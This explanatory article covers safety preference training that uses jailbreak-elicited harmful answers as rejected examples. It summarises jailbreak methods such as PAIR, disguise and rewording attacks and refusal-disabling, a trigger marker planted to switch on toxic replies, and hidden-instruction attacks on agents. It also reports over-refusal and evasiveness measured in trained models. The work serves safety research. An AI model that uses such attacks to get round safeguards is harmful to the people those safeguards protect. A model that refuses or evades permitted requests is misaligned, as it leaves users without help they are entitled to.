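# Harmful responses from red-team attacks as rejected examples in safety preference training

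## What is a rejected response in safety training?

Safety preference training is one of the last stages in building a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. By that stage, the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. Developers then train it on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a better answer called the chosen response, and a worse answer called the rejected response. The training adjusts the model so that the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. In safety training, the rejected response is usually a harmful answer, such as usable help with a crime.

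Most chat models refuse openly dangerous requests, so developers often have to use red teaming to obtain harmful answers. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. A common tool is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. The harmful answer then becomes the rejected response in a preference pair.

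*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives a mild example in which a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app that doesn't exist. Its second answer explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, advises against it and mentions possible legal trouble. The researchers trained their model to imitate the second answer. Safety preference training would keep both, with the warning as the chosen response and the app recommendation as the rejected one.

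### Imitating refusals

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, is the simpler method and usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with answers worth copying and, for safety, mix in harmful prompts paired with refusals. Training then lowers a quantity called the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer to copy, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset. The formula averages over the dataset's $|\mathcal{D}|$ examples. The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole answer. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so this probability is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn. The more probability the model gives to the answer in the dataset, the lower the loss.

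*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making about 5% of the training data refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to some 95% of harmful prompts.

Safety training uses harmful text as rejected examples because imitating refusals doesn't show the model what to avoid. The harmful answer doesn't appear in the formula above. Because probabilities sum to one, making a refusal more likely makes the other possible answers less likely in total, but the loss doesn't determine which ones. A harmful answer could remain the model's second most likely reply, and a jailbreak that makes the refusal less likely would bring it out.

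*ORPO* (2024) adds a penalty on the disfavoured answer to ordinary fine-tuning and tracks the probability of both chosen and rejected responses during training. The probability of the rejected responses fell, while that of the chosen responses stayed about as high as under fine-tuning alone. The method penalises disfavoured answers of any sort, whether harmful or merely poor.

### The DPO loss

Much of the work on rejected responses uses or modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler alternative to an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and these comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Developers train a reward model to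 predict the comparisons, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model.

The shortcut begins with a standard assumption about the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It puts the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is a hidden reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The RLHF problem also has a known best solution, a model $\pi^*$, and rearranging that solution expresses the reward in terms of the model itself:

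$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and nobody can compute it cheaply. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which training has changed the probability of an answer. The DPO loss is then:

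$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is now a set of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). The model being trained assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to a whole response $y$ given the prompt $x$. The reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training, assigns it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. DPO measures change against this copy, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to it.

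Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal one, both logarithms are zero, and the loss on any pair is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the quantity inside $\sigma$ rises from 0 to about 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, more strongly for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Only the gap between the two ratios matters, so the loss can also fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the harmful one drops further.

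Later papers still use the formula. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on it to train against generated attacks, and *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) uses it as the baseline to improve on.

### From red-team dialogues to deliberate negatives

Learning from harmful answers is older than DPO. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly in open-ended conversations. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, and about 50 workers accounted for about 80% of the total. At each turn, a worker saw two replies from the model and picked the more harmful one. Showing two replies doubled the chances of catching bad behaviour and also produced pairs in which the picked reply was the worse of the two. The researchers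 did not define "harmful" and relied on the workers' judgement.

"Better" meant little here. Both replies came from the model under attack, and the less harmful of two samples could still be harmful.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the data to train a chatbot. Their base dataset contained 42,000 red-team comparisons and 44,000 in which workers had asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. They used these comparisons to train a preference model, which gives higher scores to better replies, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's scores. Ganguli and colleagues also tried the preference model without further training the chatbot, by generating sixteen replies at a time and keeping only the two least harmful. These systems were the hardest to attack at every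 size tested. From reading the replies, Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that the systems tended to be harmless by being evasive, but they did not measure this.

The models trained by reinforcement learning had the same trouble. Bai and colleagues report that, at an earlier stage of the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user voiced displeasure. They think this happened because a stock "I can't answer that" is enough for a very good score on red-team prompts. It requires only that the model recognise a harmful request, which is easier to learn than being helpful. The data also held few examples of a really good answer to a harmful request, one that explains the problem and perhaps talks the user out of it, because workers had always picked the worse reply and continued the conversation from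 there. The researchers partly corrected the balance by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also wanted workers to pick the best reply instead, but in early trials some workers found it confusing to try to provoke harmful replies while choosing the harmless ones.

*Constitutional AI*, published by the same company later that year, says more directly that the crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. The two explanations are compatible, because when a worker marked a harmful reply as the worse of a pair, the other reply became the preferred one, even if it was a bland, unhelpful refusal. The paper's remedy was to train the model to explain its refusals, and to tell the people comparing models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

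In these 2022 systems, the harmful text affected the chatbot only through the scorer. DPO put that text directly into the chatbot's loss, so the choice of text mattered more. Kim and Lee (2024) were early to generate harmful text deliberately, in *Adversarial DPO*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on toxic dialogues tagged with a marker, so that it would write a toxic reply whenever the marker was present. They then used those replies as negatives in a penalty term added to the usual loss on preference pairs.

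The results show a tradeoff between toxicity and evasiveness that later papers argue over. On a test set of adversarial conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge, ordinary DPO cut toxic replies from 4.7% to 0.1% but raised evasive ones from 35.1% to 56.0%. Adversarial DPO started from the model trained on toxic dialogues and cut its toxic replies from 13.3% to 1.2%, while evasive replies rose only from 31.7% to 33.9%. Because the starting points differ, it is fairer to compare adversarial DPO with ordinary DPO applied to that same model, which ended with 0.2% toxic and 41.5% evasive replies. In that comparison, adversarial DPO produced fewer evasive replies but slightly more toxic ones. These results come from single training runs on an old, small model.

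Researchers have since chosen both sides of safety pairs more deliberately. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes 10,000 unsafe queries from a public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, pairs a safe chosen response with an unsafe rejected one, and drops any query that lacks either. *STAIR* (2025) describes comparison data in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the refusals. For 3,000 jailbreak prompts in that set, the rejected responses came from the model to be trained. Researchers call such responses self-generated, or on-policy. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) builds a separate dataset for each model from questions which that model answers unsafely. The chosen side has changed at least as much as the rejected side. In 2022 the chosen response was whichever sample was less bad, and now it is often a refusal that a stronger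 model wrote for the purpose. The older data is still in use. Wang and colleagues, for example, train on 42,537 of the 2022 harmlessness pairs.

### Measuring the two outcomes

The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that draw a response judged harmful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a behaviour $y$ that an attacker wants, an attack method $g$ and a target model $f$:

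$$\text{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

The attack method turns the behaviour into $N$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The target model writes a response $f_T(x_i)$ of up to $T$ tokens to each, and a judge model $c$ returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Varying $T$ changed success rates by up to 30% under an older scoring method, so HarmBench fixes it at 512 tokens.

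HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that combine text with an image. They fall into seven categories:

- cybercrime
- chemical and biological weapons and drugs
- copyright violation
- misinformation
- harassment
- other illegal activities
- general harm

The researchers wrote the behaviours guided by the usage policies of four AI companies. They reserve 410 for final testing, and developers of attacks and defences may not tune on these. One hundred of the text behaviours include a passage of context to make the request too specific for a search engine to answer.

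AdvBench, from 2023, is simpler. It contains 520 behaviours, each written as a self-contained request. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that AdvBench was the dataset reused most often. They also show that a success rate means little without knowing which attack was used. They ran two attacks on all 520 behaviours against two older Llama models. One attack adds optimised text to the prompt, and a human annotator judged that it succeeded 4% to 5% of the time. The other disables refusal inside the model. Its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher, depending on the model and on the judge, since judges often disagree about the same response.

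Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for it with 250 safe prompts written by hand, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with an innocent second meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others name a harmless target, as in gutting a fish, or a harmless setting, as in building a weapon in Minecraft. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts that differ by a small edit, which make it possible to detect models that answer everything. The scoring separates full refusals from partial ones, in which the model objects and then answers. Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%.

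By 2024 good models could answer nearly all of XSTest properly, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of safe prompts that seem harmful. One model generates harmful requests and rewrites each into five harmless ones that still look suspicious. Three other models then vote on whether each rewrite is safe. OR-Bench contains 80,000 safe prompts across ten categories, a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models of the time refused, and 600 toxic prompts as a control.

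The control is necessary because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. Those models date from 2024 or earlier and were trained in many different ways, so the correlation does not show that harmful training examples were the cause. But it does mean that a falling attack success rate proves little by itself, so Cherednichenko and Klypa report results on all four test sets. Researchers still dispute whether training on elicited harmful answers helps a model recognise harmful requests under more disguises or makes it readier to refuse whatever looks suspicious.

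## Where do the harmful responses come from?

Developers can get harmful answers for preference pairs in several ways. They can reuse conversations in which people provoked a chatbot, or run jailbreaks on the model they are training and keep what it writes. They can also steer a model into producing toxic text, or ask a different model that rarely refuses. These sources differ in cost, in how harmful the text is, and in whether the model being trained would ever have written it.

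### Human dialogues and labelled sets

The cheapest way to get harmful responses is to reuse existing datasets. Anthropic released the comparisons from its 2022 work as HH-RLHF, which contains over 160,000 dialogues according to Kim and Lee. Its labels only show which of two replies was preferred, so the rejected one may be harmless. Bot Adversarial Dialogue, a 2021 dataset, suits the purpose better because its labels mark each reply as safe or unsafe. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, tried to get harmful replies from it, and labelled its replies.

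PKU-SafeRLHF also has safety labels, but developers don't always use them for every pair. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* uses them for its 10,000 unsafe queries but keeps the dataset's original preferences for its 10,000 safe queries, so in half of the training data the rejected response is just the less preferred one.

The main drawback of old answers, which better labels don't fix, is that they come from other models, often weaker ones, and the model in training might never write anything similar. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes two attempts to use ready-made pairs on successive versions of a small Brazilian Portuguese model. One set of pairs came from the harmful part of a Portuguese dataset, and the other included about 28,400 harmless and harmful pairs that third parties had published. Neither set stopped the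 model from complying with harmful requests.

### The model's own answers

Developers can instead attack the model they are training. They send it jailbreak prompts, sample several answers to each, and have a judge model score them. The worst answer becomes the rejected response, so every rejected response is one the model itself wrote under attack. The best answer often becomes the chosen response.

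For each of 20,000 jailbreak prompts, *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) samples four outputs from models that reason before they answer, and each output includes both the reasoning and the final answer. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) samples eight answers per harmful prompt but uses them for reinforcement learning, not DPO. Egida, the dataset behind *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, also takes its rejected responses from the models under attack.

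This takes more computing than downloading a dataset, and the developer has to repeat it for each new model because the answers show one model's weaknesses. It can also fail. In another attempt, Menezes and colleagues paired good refusals with harmful answers that their model had written. By the end of training the model ranked nearly all the pairs correctly, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. They think a small dataset could not overcome the model's strong habit of complying. The loss compares two complete answers supplied in the data, while in use the model's behaviour depends heavily on the first token it picks. The result is little evidence about which source works best, because the model and test were so small and ready-made pairs failed too.

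### A model steered to be toxic

Kim and Lee made their model write toxic replies whenever it saw a marker. They expected replies within the model's own range to be more useful than text from elsewhere. Their method, Adversarial DPO, has four steps:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on ordinary dialogues from HH-RLHF, plus 8,000 from Bot Adversarial Dialogue that end in an unsafe reply. In the unsafe ones they placed the marker after the user's message.
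2. They took other HH-RLHF dialogues, removed the last reply, and sampled three new ones from the model, two without the marker and one with it.
3. A larger Llama 2 chat model compared the two ordinary replies and labelled one chosen and the other rejected. Kim and Lee dropped the dialogue if it found both acceptable or neither.
4. They trained on the chosen, rejected and toxic replies together.

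The loss adds a second comparison to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l,\,y_t)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(R_\beta + R_\gamma\big)$$

$$R_\beta = \beta\big(\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l)\big)$$

$$R_\gamma = \gamma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t \mid x)}\right)$$

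$R_\beta$ is the quantity from ordinary DPO, where $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of a reply's probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference model. $R_\gamma$ has the same form, but it compares the chosen reply with the toxic reply $y_t$ and measures change against $\pi_{\text{tox}}$, a frozen copy of the model that sees the marker. The number $\gamma$ sets the weight of this comparison.

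Both copies are frozen, so they add only constants to the sum. The training signal therefore pushes the probability of the chosen reply up with weight $\beta + \gamma$, the rejected reply down with weight $\beta$, and the toxic reply down with weight $\gamma$. In the best run these weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The choice of $\pi_{\text{tox}}$ still affects the size of each example's gradient. The marker makes toxic replies more likely and good ones less likely, so $R_\gamma$ will usually be above zero before training begins. This makes the gradient smaller, as if the model had already partly learned the example.

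The toxicity and evasiveness figures given earlier come from adversarial conversations. Kim and Lee also tested the models on ordinary ones, where nobody was trying to provoke them and almost no reply was toxic:

| Training | Coherent replies, adversarial conversations | Coherent replies, ordinary conversations | Evasive replies, ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without toxic dialogues | 86.0% | 91.3% | 9.4% |
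| The same, then DPO | 91.5% | 81.5% | 23.7% |
| Fine-tuning with toxic dialogues | 73.8% | 98.5% | 2.2% |
| The same, then DPO | 89.8% | 87.7% | 10.9% |
| The same, then Adversarial DPO | 92.6% | 98.0% | 2.7% |

Plain DPO made the model more evasive even when there was nothing to evade, while Adversarial DPO barely changed its evasiveness. Kim and Lee argue that when the labels don't make clear why one reply was preferred, the model can keep the loss low by giving vague answers, and that a plainly toxic example makes the criterion clearer. The results in the table are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. GPT-4's scores also agreed less with human annotators on evasiveness than on the other two measures (an F1 score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

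The method needed little compute. Training took about 17 hours on four A100 graphics processors, and labelling took another 12. But the finished model still contains a switch for toxic behaviour, and Kim and Lee warn that someone could trigger it by accident or on purpose.

The marker also doesn't guarantee that a reply is harmful. In one example from the paper, a user asks how to make an illegal drug. In the ordinary rejected reply, the assistant offers to share what it knows. In the supposedly toxic reply, the assistant denies any experience with that drug and offers to talk about psychedelics instead, which is arguably less harmful.

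### A weakly aligned model told to comply

A developer can get harmful responses without the attacks or the special fine-tuning by asking a model with little safety training. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, a study of how safety training changes a model's internal workings. They wanted harmful answers as rejected examples for training Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama 3.1 tended to refuse some of the requests. So they instructed Hermes 3, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with weaker safeguards, to answer everything. For the chosen responses, they instructed Llama 3.1 405B to refuse and explain why.

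They then reversed the procedure for harmless requests from OR-Bench, using a helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one. The training set had 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless requests, so a model that learned to refuse everything would get half of the pairs wrong.

DPO worked against the attacks used in training. In one of these, PAIR, a model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. Before training, answers under PAIR scored 0.744 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. After DPO with the largest number of disguised examples, they scored zero on requests that were not in the training set. The model's score for answering harmless OR-Bench prompts stayed high, at 0.957 before training and 0.983 after. But the model became worse at predicting ordinary instruction-following text, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 7.10 to 8.42.

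Harmful answers are easy to collect in large numbers from a compliant model such as Hermes 3. But they show what Hermes 3 would write, and the model in training may have different weaknesses. AIDSAFE, a method for producing safety data, instead uses an agent that misleads the model into giving a bad answer.

### Keeping or removing the disguise

A jailbreak usually wraps a plain request in a disguise, such as a fictional scene or a role for the model to play. Once the attack has produced a harmful answer, the developer has to decide whether the preference pair should contain the whole disguised prompt or only the plain request.

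Keeping the attack's disguise in the prompt trains the model on the kind of input where it fails. A well-trained model would probably have refused the plain request already, so the harmful answer was very unlikely to begin with. DPO can still lower the loss by making that answer even less likely, but this may not change what the model does under attack. The advantage of the plain request is that it ties the refusal to the harmful content instead of the disguise.

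A model trained on prompts that keep the disguise may learn to recognise the disguise. Pan and colleagues found evidence of this in a version of their model trained by supervised fine-tuning. One pattern in its internal activity responded to the imaginary scenarios and forced friendly openings typical of PAIR. When they removed that pattern, the model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused other kinds of attack. It had learned a response specific to PAIR as well as a more general response to harmful subjects.

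They also designed an attack that rewords a request to avoid the words that trigger a refusal. They varied how many requests appeared in disguised form, from 10 to 160 per type of attack, and filled the rest of the harmful half with plain requests. The rewording attack was the hardest to train away. With 160 per type, DPO reduced PAIR's score to zero, while the rewording attack's score fell from 0.677 to 0.213.

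Many developers mix plain and disguised harmful prompts. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced the WildJailbreak dataset, which has both kinds, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* samples from both. The dataset also has harmless prompts in similar disguises, so that the disguise alone doesn't predict the right answer. After supervised fine-tuning on the full mix, an older 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 1.7% of the dataset's disguised harmful test prompts and refused 1.6% of the disguised harmless ones. Those test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so new kinds of disguise would be harder.

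With agents, which read files and carry out tasks, the developer can't remove the attack from the prompt. The user's task is harmless, and the attack is an instruction hidden in a document the agent reads. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a defence called SecAlign, trained on 30,000 such examples in which the rejected response carries out the hidden instruction and the chosen one does not. The trained model also refused harmless technical documents that contained similar words, such as instructions for switching off a security check in a test environment.

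### Discarding failed attacks

Many attacks fail because the model refuses. If a refusal enters the data as the rejected response, training makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore filter out refusals before they build preference pairs.

*Adaptive and Explicit safe* keeps a prompt only if the best and worst of its four answers differ enough in score:

$$\max_j R(r_j) - \min_j R(r_j) \geq \delta$$

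Here $R(r_j)$ is the score of answer $j$, and $\delta$ is the smallest gap the developer will accept. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* applies a simpler rule and drops any prompt whose eight answers are all safe or all unsafe. That left 13,700 training prompts when the model reasoned first and 6,700 when it did not.

Filters that keep only prompts with both a harmful and a safe answer discard more prompts as the model gets safer. If each answer to a prompt has an independent chance $p$ of being harmful, the chance that $k$ answers include at least one of each kind is $1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$. When $p$ is 5%, four samples give a usable pair 19% of the time and eight samples 34%. When $p$ is 1%, the figures drop to about 4% and 8%. A developer can make up the difference with more samples or stronger attacks, but both cost more.

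These filters also discard prompts on which the attack always works. The model needs training on these prompts the most, but it never produces a safe response to them that could serve as the chosen example. A developer can keep such prompts by taking the chosen response from another source, as Pan and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 405B.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also uses some prompts on which every attack failed. It gives each answer a helpfulness score $r$ and a harm score $c$, where a negative $c$ means the answer is safe. If any answers are unsafe, the one with the highest $c$ becomes the rejected response. If all are safe and helpful, the rejected response is the one with the highest $r \times c$, which is the weakest in combined safety and helpfulness because $c$ is negative. Such a pair can still teach the model something about quality, but its rejected response is not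 harmful, so the dataset can contain fewer harmful examples than its size suggests.

### Borderline completions

Many answers are borderline completions, which are only partly or mildly unsafe and so are harder to filter than refusals or full sets of dangerous instructions. They can arise when a model starts to comply and then holds back, or when it uses alarming language without giving any usable detail. Some attacks escalate gradually over a conversation, so the early replies may be only slightly objectionable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, notes that attacks in less widely used languages often produced poor answers. The model also sometimes misunderstood requests that used slang or cultural references, and those replies were not truly harmful.

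Safety training makes borderline answers more common among the attacks that still succeed. *AnchorRep* (2026) checked 13 successful jailbreaks of a model it had trained to resist attack. Simple pattern-matching rules could not settle any of them, so all 13 needed a judge model. Many of the answers flagged by the judging system had what the paper calls "hollow-danger patterns", whereas the remaining jailbreaks of older defences were genuinely harmful. A developer who keeps collecting rejected examples from an increasingly safe model can expect more of these ambiguous answers.

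Automated judges make mistakes when deciding whether a response is harmful. In a benchmark of the judging system used in *AnchorRep*, about 15% of the answers it flagged were not jailbreaks, and it missed 28% of the real ones. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) compared Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, with human labels on 513 answers, and they disagreed on 50. Of the 205 answers that Llama Guard labeled unsafe, people considered 30 safe. If a developer picked rejected responses this way, roughly one in seven would be acceptable to people, and training would make the model less likely to give such answers. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4o agreed with people at least 80% of the time and calls this state of the art.

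Labeling responses as harmful is difficult partly because "unsafe" has no clear boundary. The same paragraph of chemistry might be fine in reply to a student and harmful as one step of a plan. Meta's developers found that both people and models had much more trouble labeling prompts than responses, and that people did slightly better on borderline prompts. Judges can also fail without any visible error. Menezes and colleagues discovered that the Claude model they used as a judge would not score two of six safety questions, whatever the answer was. Their earlier reports gave the average of the other four with no mention of the missing scores. In a data pipeline, the same fault would silently remove some of the most sensitive prompts.

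### What developers disclose

Technical reports usually say less about safety pairs than research papers do. Meta's older reports describe the raw material but not the exact pairs. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta produced safer answers by putting an instruction to be safe and responsible before the prompt. Meta then trained the model on those answers with the instruction removed, so that the model would answer that way without being told.

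Meta used its red teams' findings to improve the safety data for Llama 3. It kept adding adversarial and borderline examples while tracking both harmful answers and false refusals. It also reversed the Llama 2 technique by writing prompts that stopped the model from refusing. Meta used the resulting unsafe answers to train Llama Guard 3, which labels text and doesn't chat with users.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a set of open models, gives the full recipe, in which harmfulness plays little part. Four models answer each prompt, and GPT-4o rates the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. None of these criteria directly penalizes harm, and a refusal could even score lower than a harmful answer on helpfulness. The developers tried adding CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline, but left it out of the final mix, which they chose for its average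 performance across many tests.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) later found that preference training on the Tulu 3 prompts slightly lowered average safety compared with the model before that training. The same happened when the pairs came from two small models, with the larger one's answer as the chosen response. In one case the larger model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, so the chosen responses may have been less safe than the rejected ones. The paper leaves open how to build pairs that improve safety. *Olmo 3* (2025) still combines these larger-versus-smaller-model pairs with pairs ranked by a GPT judge, because the two kinds improve different skills.

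More recent reports include dedicated safety pairs, though sometimes very few. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe training a family of Japanese models. They sampled four answers to each safety-related prompt, and a judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for safety. The best answer had to score at least 4, but the worst only had to score one point lower, so the rejected answer could still be fairly safe. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This prevents the model from learning to prefer a certain length, but it must also remove many pairs of a short refusal and a long harmful answer. The safety set supplied 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs (0.8%) for the 8-billion-parameter model.

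Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared two sources of chosen responses for a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. In one version, the chosen response was a refusal written by a person, and the rejected response was the model's own answer. In the other, they instructed the model to refuse and used its refusal as the chosen response. The model assigned very low probability to the human refusals, and training towards them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. Training towards its own refusals did not have these side effects, so they adopted the second version.

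Li and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, and their example suggests another possible explanation. When asked about making a computer virus, the model explains the harm in its own refusal and suggests ways to protect a computer. The human-written refusal is a stock apology that would fit any question. A model that learns to prefer such an apology could easily start using it everywhere, whoever wrote it. Separating the two explanations would require testing human-written refusals that are as specific as the model's own.

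## What does the training loss do with a harmful response?

A harmful answer affects the model only through the gradient of the loss, which sets the direction and size of each change to the model's parameters. For DPO, the gradient takes a few lines to derive. Start with the margin $m$, which measures how far training has moved the chosen response relative to the rejected one:

$$m = \log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)$$

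As before, $\rho$ is the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. The loss on a single pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the reference model is frozen, so its probabilities vanish on differentiation. The chain rule then gives:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

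Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets pushes the chosen response's probability up and the second pushes the rejected response's probability down. Both terms have the same weight, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. A pair therefore has less influence as the model separates its two responses.

The table gives changes in log-probability for a pair made of a refusal and a harmful answer, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The changes are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm, so a gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

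| | Before training | Refusal rises | Refusal falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the refusal | 0 | +2 | −5 |
| Change in the harmful answer | 0 | −30 | −37 |
| Margin | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

In one trained model the refusal is about 7 times more likely than before, and in the other it is about 148 times less likely. The loss is the same for both because it depends only on the margin.

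Changing $\beta$ doesn't solve this. A larger $\beta$ makes the weight shrink at a smaller margin, which limits how far the log-probabilities of the two responses move apart but not how far both can fall. Cherednichenko and Klypa varied $\beta$ on Llama 3.1 and found that it did not predictably control how far DPO moved the model from its starting point. At $\beta = 0.01$, answer quality collapsed so badly that the attack success rate was no longer a meaningful measure of safety.

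Real training runs can resemble the last column. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a small model, Pythia-410M, on HH-RLHF. The log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.90 nats on average and that of rejected ones by 26.35, so the margin grew by 14.45. It fell by 27.55 for unrelated responses and rose by 5.85 for the outputs that were already most likely. Many rejected replies in HH-RLHF are harmless, so these results show how the loss behaves in general, not how it affects harmful text specifically.

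A large margin is therefore weak evidence of safety. In an extreme case, Menezes and colleagues' model ranked its pairs almost perfectly and still complied with harmful requests. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* reports a milder case. It uses the model's own uncertainty to measure how strongly each response depends on the request, then splits 20,000 pairs into two halves by how much the two responses differ on this measure. Training on the half with the larger differences produced larger margins but slightly worse safety. Mistral 7B scored 1.28% better on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, and 4% better on XSTest when trained on the other half.

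### When refusals become less likely

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of the chosen response during preference training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that it can make a model less safe even when the training aims only to teach refusal. They call displacement benign when the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, such as a differently worded refusal, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones, such as a set of dangerous instructions.

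Their simplest experiment used one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether a given statement was something the model would say. After some ordinary fine-tuning, they used DPO to make the model favour "No" over "Never". In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the steepest drop in the probability of "No" was from 0.85 to 0.01. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40.

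The reversal did not last. By step 25, a lower-case "no", which the model treats as a separate token, had gained the most, and "Yes" was no longer among the top gainers. The reversal also depended on the setup. Without the initial fine-tuning, it disappeared in OLMo-1B but still occurred in another small model, Gemma-2B. In Llama-3-8B, training to favour "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but that probability moved to other spellings of "yes". The experiment shows that catastrophic displacement can occur without long answers or conflicting examples.

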